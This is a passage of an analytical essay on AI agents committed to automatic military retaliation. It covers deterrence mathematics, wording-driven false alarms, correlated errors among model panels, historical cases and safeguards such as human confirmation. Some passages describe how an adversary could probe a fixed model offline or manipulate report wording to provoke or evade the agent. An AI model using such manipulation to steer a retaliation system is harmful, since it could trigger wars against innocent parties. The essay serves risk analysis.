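A government might reasonably prefer this pattern, since even one false retaliation could start a war. But ordinary testing could easily miss the pattern. Engineers who write their test reports in a harmless style could run thousands without an error, then deploy the trigger in a ministry whose style causes an error in one of every ten incidents. Replacing the model could have the same effect, since a style that was harmless with the old model might not be with the new one.

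Shared errors also matter if A's allies have committed agents of their own. Five governments that use the same model on the same news report could all retaliate over the same accident. Aambø assumes that alliance members form their judgments independently, but concedes that this is highly unlikely in reality because allies share intelligence and influence one another.

### The effect on deterrence

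False retaliation also weakens deterrence, because it punishes B when B has done nothing. Let G be what B gains by attacking and C what it loses if A retaliates. If B attacks, it expects G − RC. If it holds back and some harmless incident occurs instead, it expects −FC. B prefers to hold back when

−FC > G − RC

and rearranging gives

R − F > G/C

The detection rate alone therefore does not determine whether B is deterred. The table uses a gain of half the loss (G/C = 0.5).

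| Trigger | R | F | R − F | Is B deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false retaliations | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Many false retaliations | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Fires at every incident | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

An agent that fires at everything never misses an attack, yet it gives B no reason to refrain from one.

The condition is also useful for the drone strike on the relay, where people disagree about whether an attack occurred. B's leaders only need to compare the chance of retaliation if they send the drone with the chance if they don't, and they can do that without settling the disagreement.

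The derivation assumes that B keeps its gain even if A retaliates. This fits the relay, which stays destroyed whatever A does next, better than it fits seized territory, which A might take back. In Aambø's version, retaliation cancels the gain and the attacker doesn't count the risk of false retaliation, so with G/C = 0.5 it would attack only if R were below one third. If retaliation cancels the gain and B does count false retaliation, the trigger with R = 0.8 and F = 0.4 deters B after all, and would keep deterring it until F reached 0.7.

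A second assumption is that B compares one attack with one harmless incident. Over a longer period, false retaliation can matter more. If 100 harmless incidents occur in a year and F is 1% for each, B faces a 63% chance of retaliation even if it never attacks. If it also attacks once, and R is 0.8, the chance rises to 93%. The attack adds only 29 percentage points, which is too little to deter B when G/C = 0.5, even though R − F for a single report is 0.79. This calculation assumes that the first retaliation does all the damage, for instance by starting a war. If each retaliation instead did the same amount of further damage, false retaliation would add equally to the damage B expects from attacking and from holding back, so it would not affect B's choice.

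### When better evidence helps, and when it backfires

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) derives the same condition, with C set to 1, from a fuller model of cyber attacks. A defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal, which may indicate an attack and point to a culprit. In the basic version, the defender has made no commitment, and the loss from hitting an innocent suspect is 1. The defender retaliates against a suspect only if the benefit of punishing a guilty party exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent. A defender who values correct retaliation at 0.25 needs to be more than 75% sure the suspect is guilty.

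The defender can miss an attack, see one that never happened or blame the wrong party. In 2018, for example, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database that turned out to be a test by hackers hired by the Michigan Democratic Party. In 1998, American investigators blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

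Because of these mistakes, one country's attacks can make it easier for another to attack. If a third country starts attacking A more often, A has more reason to suspect that country after each incident and less reason to suspect B. A then retaliates against B less often, so B can attack more freely. A language model that treats each country's record as evidence would have the same effect. A trigger that fired whenever investigators had traced a weapon to B would avoid this, because it would not depend on suspicion.

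In this model, reducing false alarms either strengthens deterrence or leaves it unchanged. Improving detection also helps, as long as it doesn't make attackers harder to identify. In one invented example, Iran at first misses a third of Israel's attacks. It then learns to detect them all, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. Iran is now too unsure of the culprit to retaliate against anyone, so Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

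Even strictly better evidence can lead to more attacks. In another example, the United States sees a suspicious signal after 75% of North Korean attacks and 25% of the times North Korea doesn't attack. North Korea's gain from attacking is a third of its loss from retaliation. In equilibrium, it attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of the signals. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that proves North Korea's guilt, but they find it in only a quarter of attacks. When a suspicious signal comes without the snippet, the United States now has more reason to suspect a false alarm. It retaliates after only a third of those signals, and North Korea attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

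A defender could avoid this by fixing its response to each signal in advance, since it could then keep retaliating after suspicious signals as often as before. But A's commitment would have to cover the reasoning as well as the response. If a language model decides after each incident whether the evidence amounts to an attack, it could reason as the American analysts did, and A's commitment to retaliate "if B attacks A" would not prevent that.

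### What a good commitment looks like

When the model allows commitment, the defender chooses in advance how often to retaliate after each signal. Baliga and colleagues prove that under the best such plan, no attacker attacks more often than without commitment. But the plan doesn't have to retaliate more often after every signal. The table shows one of their examples.

| Signal | Probability if attacked | Probability if not | Retaliation without commitment | Retaliation with the best commitment |
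|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1/6 | 1/2 | Never | Never |
| Ambiguous | 1/3 | 1/3 | Half the time | Never |
| Strong | 1/2 | 1/6 | Half the time | Three-quarters of the time |

These numbers imply that, without commitment, R is 0.42 and F is 0.25, a gap of 0.17. With commitment, R falls to 0.38 and F falls further, to 0.13, so the gap grows to 0.25. In the example, the attacker's gain is sometimes a quarter of its potential loss, and on those occasions the wider gap is just enough to remove its incentive to attack.

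The ambiguous signal is equally likely whether or not an attack has occurred, so retaliating after it raises R and F by the same amount and deters nobody. The same is true of a loaded adverb in an incident report if journalists are as likely to use it about accidents as about attacks. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) similarly advises policymakers to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and to hold back when it isn't.

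The benefit of commitment in this model depends on both the defender and the attackers knowing how likely each signal is with and without an attack. A's government would have only rough guesses about how often its language model mistakes accidents for attacks. If it commits to a trigger with a high F, it gives up the chance to correct false alarms and may still not deter B.

The agent might try to compensate with a harsher threat. For the trigger with R = 0.8 and F = 0.4, doubling C lowers G/C from 0.5 to 0.25, which deters B again. Baliga and colleagues find that, in their model without commitment, giving the defender a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence, though a milder one can. But their defender chooses a weapon after seeing the evidence and can keep the most destructive one for clear cases. An agent committed to a single response would also use it on the 40% of harmless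 incidents that it mislabels as attacks. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that their result leaves out harms such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

### Does uncertainty help?

Some uncertainty about retaliation can be useful to A. If B knew that A would retaliate for the destruction of ten relays but never for nine, B could destroy nine every month. An unpredictable threshold makes this riskier for B, so someone could defend an unstable trigger as a deterrent.

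A famous argument in deterrence theory appears to support this defence. It comes from "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). A government may be unable to make a believable threat to start a catastrophic war, because nobody expects it to start one on purpose. But it can still threaten to create a risk of war, for example by moving troops to a place where a clash could escalate. The opponent only has to believe that continuing to push makes war more likely.

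This works only if the risk depends on what the opponent does. Compare two triggers that are equally unpredictable about the relay:

| What B does | Trigger that responds to damage | Trigger that responds to adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Flies a surveillance drone along the border | 5% | 30% |
| Destroys an unstaffed relay | 30% | 30% |
| Bombs a barracks | 95% | 30% |

The trigger in the middle column leaves something to chance in Schelling's sense. Destroying the relay instead of only watching it raises B's risk of retaliation by 25 percentage points, and bombing the barracks would add another 65. The trigger in the right-hand column fires 50% of the time if the report contains the word "brutally" and 10% of the time if it doesn't, and half of all reports contain it. B faces the same 30% risk whatever it does, so once it has decided to fly a surveillance drone, the risk of retaliation gives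 it no reason not to bomb the barracks.

The contrast is less stark in practice, because reporters presumably use harsh words more often about harsher acts. If "brutally" appeared in 80% of reports about barracks bombings and 20% of reports about surveillance flights, the risks would be 42% and 18%, and the trigger would deter B a little. The extra deterrence would come entirely from the link between the word and the damage. A trigger based on the damage itself would deter B more, and B would be less likely to be punished for a reporter's choice of words.

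B also has to be able to reduce the risk by backing down. If A's judgment depends on wording, A could retaliate for a surveillance flight because a journalist called it an "assault", even after B has ordered its aircraft home. Sensitivity to wording is therefore mostly a disadvantage, although uncertainty about A's threshold can be useful to A.

### People who can influence the description

If the label depends on wording, B can also try to avoid retaliation by influencing how people describe the incident. It could quickly issue its own account in neutral language and hope that news agencies repeat it. That lowers R for attacks that B really makes. Governments already try to shape first reports, so B could do this without knowing anything about language models, although a published trigger condition would give it a stronger reason to try.

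A third country that wants A and B to fight has the opposite incentive. Suppose it has a 30% chance of getting A's agent to retaliate against B during some period, regardless of B's conduct. For a trigger with R = 0.8 and F = 0.1, the chance of retaliation if B attacks becomes

1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86

and the chance if B holds back becomes

1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37

The gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.49, just below the 0.5 needed to deter B in the earlier example. The third country makes false retaliation much more likely and also weakens B's reason to avoid a real attack.

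States already disguise who is behind cyber attacks. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues extend their model to such operations and find that, other things equal, a country is more attractive to imitate if it is more aggressive, or if its attacks are easier to detect, identify or copy. Imitating such a country protects the imitator because suspicion falls mainly on the country being imitated. If a language model is more likely to judge an event a hostile act by B because of B's record, B would be an obvious country to imitate for anyone trying to provoke A's agent.

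Influencing how an event is described is presumably easier than staging an attack, and it may not look like wrongdoing. A's own officials can do it too. For example, a minister could insist on the word "unprovoked" to support a war or "incident" to oppose one.

### What human checks did in practice

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. The system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack instead of passing the warning up the chain of command. No such evidence arrived. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so we can't know that reporting it would have led to a missile attack. But the check worked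 because he could look for evidence elsewhere and was willing to break protocol while he did.

Twenty years later, a similar check failed. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado happened to match them as it began its descent.

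A human crew decided to fire, but the crew had little basis for disagreeing with the computer. The Tornado didn't answer the coded radio query that identifies friendly aircraft, and the inquiry concluded that the aircraft's equipment had a fault. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

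According to the Ministry of Defence's account, the crew followed the rules, and if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A's trigger could go wrong in a similar way. A broad definition of "attack" would match many harmless incidents, and an official who saw only the model's verdicts, with a minute to approve each, would probably approve nearly all of them.

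The Soviet Union also built something close to a committed agent. Perimeter, often known in the West as Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. Accounts conflict on how automatic it was. In 1992, one former Soviet general said the system could launch every missile automatically once sensors registered light, radiation and a pressure wave. Another said the leadership had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Most recent accounts describe a semi-automatic system that left the final decision to people.

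Valery Yarynich, one of the system's developers, described how it worked. A senior official first had to switch it on during a crisis. It then checked its sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and tested whether its links to the General Staff were working. If the links were working and some time passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to use it.

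Yarynich thought that the system made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received an unverified warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he was killed. A committed agent could give A's leaders similar confidence, but only if it required evidence that an accident was unlikely to produce. Perimeter responded to physical effects and a loss of contact, neither of which depended on how a report was worded. An agent that responded to the first written report of a drone strike would deprive leaders of the time to wait that Perimeter was supposed to give them.

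By most accounts, Perimeter was also usually switched off, so it had far fewer chances to make a mistake. If A switched its trigger on for only five of the 100 harmless incidents in the earlier example, the chance of a false retaliation would fall from 63% to about 5%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because A would switch the trigger on during crises, when officials and journalists are most likely to describe an accident as an attack.

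## Ways to make a trigger steadier and what they cost

If A rarely switches the trigger on, it has fewer chances to make a mistake, but its labels are just as unstable while it is on. A can try to make the labels more stable or change what the agent does with a doubtful one. Many of these remedies lower the detection rate R as well as the false retaliation rate F.

### Voting over repeated runs

The simplest remedy is to run the model several times on the same report and act on the majority verdict. This works well against occasional random errors. With the fishing boat, a 1% chance of "met" each week gave A a 41% chance of a false retaliation within a year. Requiring "met" from at least two of three runs reduces that to 1.5%.

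Voting does much less to reduce variation caused by wording. In the earlier example, the probability of "met" is 0.1 for half the possible wordings of the relay report and 0.7 for the other half.

| Runs per verdict | Fires on a 0.1 wording | Fires on a 0.7 wording | Fires overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 3% | 78% | 41% |
| 11 | Under 0.1% | 92% | 46% |
| 101 | Almost never | Over 99.9% | 50% |

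With a vote over 101 runs, half the wordings almost always get a "no" and the other half a "yes". All the remaining variance comes from wording, as it does at a temperature of 0. Two verdicts on the same text agree almost every time, but verdicts on two independently worded reports disagree 50% of the time, up from 48%. Voting also raises the chance of retaliating over the relay from 0.4 to 0.5, although nobody changed the condition or chose a stricter policy.

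Voting over repeated runs generally pushes each probability towards 0 or 1. R rises for attacks that the model usually detects and falls for those it usually misses. F falls almost to zero if the errors are random, but not if they come from wording. If F is 2% because the model always answers "met" for one in fifty descriptions of a stray patrol, it will still be 2% after a thousand runs per report.

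Even sampling noise shrinks slowly with more runs when the vote is close. If the relay report has a 0.55 probability of "met", a majority vote over 101 runs still returns "not met" about 16% of the time. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes the same problem in models that checked each proof 12 times with one prompt. When a model was uncertain, its vote count stayed near the threshold and the verdict changed from one attempt to the next.

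Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. Giving more weight to confident runs doesn't seem to help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven such schemes with eight models on five benchmarks, and none was reliably better than a plain majority vote.

### Voting over rewordings

A could instead have software write many neutral versions of the report, run each through the model once and take the majority verdict. For the relay, the average probability of "met" is 0.4, so the usual verdict would be "not met" whichever wording A's officials had used. The trigger would still fire about 25% of the time with 11 rewordings, and about 2% of the time with 101.

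This lowers F whenever most descriptions of a harmless incident produce the right label, because a few misleading wordings no longer determine the result. But if A's government considers the relay strike an attack, this also lowers R for that strike from 0.4 to 0.02.

The result also depends on the mix of rewordings. If the paraphrasing software produced the second kind of wording three times out of four, the average would be 0.55 and the usual verdict would become "met". A would therefore have to fix and test that software too. Rewording also would not neutralise a disputed claim such as "unprovoked".

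The evidence on varied prompts comes from mathematics and is mixed. In the proof-checking study, 12 different prompts gave better and more consistent results than the best single prompt repeated 12 times. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that varying the strategy across runs did not help in competition mathematics, where choosing a stronger model mattered far more. Both studies varied the instructions for solving a problem rather than the description of an event.

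### Panels that vote on retaliation

A panel of several models would make the verdict depend less on A's choice of model. In the closest study of such a vote, Aambø, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, modelled a coalition of four countries that jointly own a deterrent. Each member has one probability of voting to retaliate after an attack and another of doing so after a false alarm. The coalition retaliates if the votes, which may carry different weights, reach a threshold.

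Raising the threshold lowers both R and F. The table shows this effect for one of Aambø's 14 settings, in which members have equal votes and each votes to retaliate after 75% of attacks and 10% of false alarms.

| Votes needed | R | F | R − F | Chance of a false retaliation in 100 harmless incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.996 | 0.344 | 0.65 | Over 99% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.949 | 0.052 | 0.90 | Over 99% |
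| 3 of 4 | 0.738 | 0.004 | 0.73 | 31% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.316 | 0.0001 | 0.32 | 1% |

A receiver operating characteristic curve plots R against F at every threshold. The area under the curve measures how well the votes separate attacks from false alarms, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes. Across the 14 settings, the average area was 0.932 with equal votes and 0.719 when one country decided alone. Unequal weights could do better than equal votes when they favoured the more accurate members, but equal votes did best when the weights favoured less accurate ones.

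R − F was usually largest at a threshold of two votes out of four. Aambø calls this majority rule, although the paper defines a majority as more than half. Excluding one setting that was close to guesswork, R averaged about 0.92 and F about 0.12.

An agent with an F of 0.12 would almost certainly retaliate by mistake at least once in 100 harmless incidents. R − F does not account for how rare attacks are, so maximising it can set the threshold too low. In the table, requiring two votes gives the largest R − F, but over 100 incidents B would almost certainly face retaliation whether or not it attacked. Requiring three votes detects fewer attacks but gives B a much better reason not to attack.

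All these figures assume the members' errors are independent. If the four countries ran the same model on the same report and always got the same label, R would be 0.75 and F 0.10 at every threshold.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models don't always agree, but their errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

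k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 votes. With that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%) and far below the 94% expected from independent errors. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature hardly changed the effective number of votes, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1.9. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, because people were also divided on many of the pairs. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes was only 2.7.

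Stronger models can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the same formula, the three models were worth only 1.4 independent votes, even though they come from different companies.

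Suppose A's panel has three models, each with an F of 2%. If their errors were independent, two or more would be wrong on only 0.12% of harmless incidents, and A would have an 11% chance of a false retaliation over 100 such incidents. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, any given pair would be wrong together on 1.1% of harmless incidents, and A's chance of a false retaliation over the same 100 would be at least 68%. The correlation comes from a different task, so this example only illustrates how much the independence assumption matters.

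Adding weaker models to a vote makes the errors more independent, but the added votes are less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all 11 was less accurate than that of the three models named above on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of legal knowledge, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

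*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to panels. It reports that committees of different models had errors independent enough for majority voting to work in practice. It also proves that if more than half the models keep giving the same correct verdict however someone rewords the input, the panel's verdict can't change, whatever the other models do. The same reasoning applies when the shared verdict is wrong.

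Stability is what matters for the relay, since people don't agree on a correct label. A panel helps if its members' labels flip on different incidents and after different edits, and earlier results suggest they often do. The three models in the study of split court decisions gave unstable answers to mostly different questions, and Messing found that the same rewording affected different judges differently. A panel may therefore make verdicts steadier even where it barely improves their accuracy. But it would not remove a bias that most of its members share, such as a preference for one country over another.

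### Changing what the model reads, or the model itself

Software could delete words such as "brutally" from the report and replace the countries' names with "Country 1" and "Country 2". This would remove the effect of the loaded words, and also the effect of the names unless places and weapons still identify the countries. The model's answers would still vary with sampling noise and the remaining wording, and the software could introduce errors when it edits the report.

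If a trigger relies on loaded words, deleting them from the reports makes it steadier but doesn't make it a better deterrent. The trigger described earlier fired on 50% of reports containing "brutally" and 10% of the others. With the word deleted, it would fire on 10% of all reports. R and F would both fall from 30% to 10%, so they would still be equal and B would still have no reason to hold back. Deletion can also remove evidence, because "unprovoked" may be true, and B's record matters if the condition depends on intent.

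A classifier trained on human-coded incidents should be less sensitive to wording, as the specially trained models in the West Africa study were. It should have a higher R and a lower F on incidents like those in its training data, but its verdict on a new kind of weapon would be hard to predict. Purpose-built classifiers may also be poor at catching a general model's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested JEV and a similar product, the Decider, and found that their errors correlated with those of general language models, which also made nearly all of JEV's confident errors.

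Keeping one model version permanently on A's own computers removes the variation that upgrades cause, but does not reduce sampling noise or sensitivity to wording. R and F should stay close to what A measured in testing until weapons and tactics change. However, if B obtained a copy of the fixed model, it could test thousands of plans and press statements on it, then choose the most damaging attack that the model labels "not met".

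### Conditions built from observable facts

A's government could also write a condition that needs less interpretation, such as "if a weapon launched by B's forces destroys property in A worth more than $1 million". A model applying it wouldn't have to decide what "attack" means or judge intent. The adjectives in a report should matter little, and different models given the same figures should rarely disagree. A might need a language model only to extract those figures from reports. Investigators would still have to establish who launched the weapon and what it destroyed.

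Such a condition should have a high R and a low F when measured against its own wording. But A would have to retaliate even for an expensive accident, and B could destroy a $900,000 relay every month without punishment.

Strategists call this gradual encroachment salami tactics. Altman and Miller examine how governments can exploit the weaknesses of each red line against the spread of nuclear weapons to advance their programmes while limiting the punishment. For example, a red line at nuclear testing would let a country build a weapon as long as it didn't test it. A could add up the damage over a year, but B could still keep the total just below the annual limit.

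A condition is harder to exploit if B can't approach it in small steps. As *credible commitments* explains, American troops in Europe served as a trip-wire during the Cold War. They could not have defeated the Soviet army, but overcoming them would have taken a force so large that nobody could have doubted Soviet intentions. A could post a few soldiers at the relay and make an armed assault on them the condition. That would put the soldiers at risk, and a single stray drone could still kill them, which would again leave it unclear whether B meant to attack.

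### An "undecided" answer

A trigger could return "undecided" when its runs, rewordings or models disagree, because disagreement is a useful sign that a verdict may be wrong. In Kohli's study, the panel was right on 90.9% of items when all nine models agreed and on 63.1% when at least one dissented. However, the models were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 items, and their unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

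The effect on R and F depends on what the agent does after "undecided". If it does nothing, the extra answer makes "met" harder to reach, which lowers both rates. In Aambø's four-member example, requiring all four votes instead of two cuts F from 5% to 0.01%, but it also cuts R from 95% to 32%. Labels can still flip between "undecided" and "met" for incidents near the new threshold.

Doing nothing can still be the right policy, as it was after the ambiguous signal in the earlier example, but that policy would give B a reason to make its attacks look ambiguous.

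### Delay and human confirmation

An official could check every "met" verdict before the agent acts. Suppose the trigger has R = 0.9 and F = 0.02, and the official blocks 90% of the false alarms but also mistakenly blocks 10% of the correct verdicts. R falls to 0.81 and F to 0.002. Over 100 harmless incidents, the chance of at least one false retaliation drops from 87% to 18%.

But an official with the power to block a verdict could also refuse to retaliate after a real attack, for the same reasons that made A's threat hard to believe. If the official retaliates only half the time when convinced of an attack, R falls to about 0.41, which is too low to deter B if B's gain is half of what it would lose. An official who approves almost every verdict, as the Patriot crew's training encouraged, would leave both rates nearly unchanged.

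A delay can give investigators time to establish the facts without giving anyone a general veto. A's agent could retaliate 30 days after a "met" verdict unless investigators established that B had not attacked. Take the trigger with R = 0.8 and F = 0.4, which did not deter B when G/C was 0.5. Suppose 30 days of checks reduce F to 0.1 and leave R unchanged, but B uses the time to prepare, so retaliation does it 10% less harm. G/C rises to 0.56, but R − F rises from 0.4 to 0.7, so the slower trigger deters B. This assumes that A can still retaliate after 30 days, which might not be true if B's first strike were aimed at A's weapons or at the agent itself.

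### A response scaled to confidence

The severity of the response could depend on the share of runs that return "met". For example, it could be zero up to 50% and then rise steadily to full strength at 100%. If 55% of runs on the relay report returned "met", A would respond at one-tenth of full strength. If an editor's rewording lowered the share to 45%, A would not respond at all. The wording would still affect the outcome, but much less than if a majority vote decided between full retaliation and none.

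If A scales its response, the average severity after attacks replaces R, and the average severity after harmless incidents replaces F. If B cares only about its average loss, a guaranteed response at half strength deters it as much as a 50% chance of full retaliation. A false retaliation would often be milder, and A could choose reversible responses, such as sanctions.

However, the share of "met" verdicts does not measure how strong the evidence is. Even a mild response will not deter anyone if the signal that triggers it is equally likely whether or not an attack happened.

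In Baliga and colleagues' model, giving a defender a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence. A defender who has made no commitment may be tempted to use the milder option in uncertain cases that would otherwise have led to strong retaliation, and so can benefit from promising never to use it. An agent with a fixed schedule of responses can't choose a milder response than the schedule sets after an incident, but the officials who write the schedule could make it too mild from the start.

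### Does a weaker commitment still deter?

An "undecided" answer, a delay or human check, and a scaled response all weaken A's commitment to retaliate, and one could argue that they defeat its purpose. A bound itself because B did not believe that A would choose to retaliate. These remedies let B hope for an inconclusive verdict, a reluctant official or a token response, and B could try to bring one about by releasing evidence of a malfunction. On this view, A has to accept some risk of false retaliation to keep its threat believable.

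The argument is strongest when B has a lot to gain. If G/C is 0.85, the unchecked trigger with R = 0.9 and F = 0.02 deters B, because the gap of 0.88 is larger than G/C. Adding the careful official from the earlier example lowers the gap to 0.81, so B attacks.

The argument for weaker commitments depends on the same condition. A slow or mild response can deter B if it reliably follows real attacks and rarely follows anything else. Suppose G/C is 0.5 at full strength and A limits itself to 60% of that, which raises G/C to 0.83. If A responds only in clear cases, with R = 0.95 and F = 0.01 for the kind of attack it wants to prevent, the gap of 0.94 still deters B. A full-strength response with R = 0.8 and F = 0.4 does not, because the gap is only 0.4. A government is also more likely to keep a commitment that has not made it attack an innocent country.

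A's threat stays mostly credible if investigators may reconsider only whether B's forces launched the drone, but if officials may reconsider whether retaliation is worth a war, the threat is no more credible than it was without the trigger. The two questions are hard to keep separate, because an official who wants to avoid a war can always claim that the evidence is unclear.

Commitment can also be partial. Baliga and colleagues point out that a military can announce a doctrine and penalise commanders who violate it. Similarly, A could make it difficult, but not impossible, to overrule its agent, for example by requiring officials to publish the evidence that convinced them that B had not attacked.
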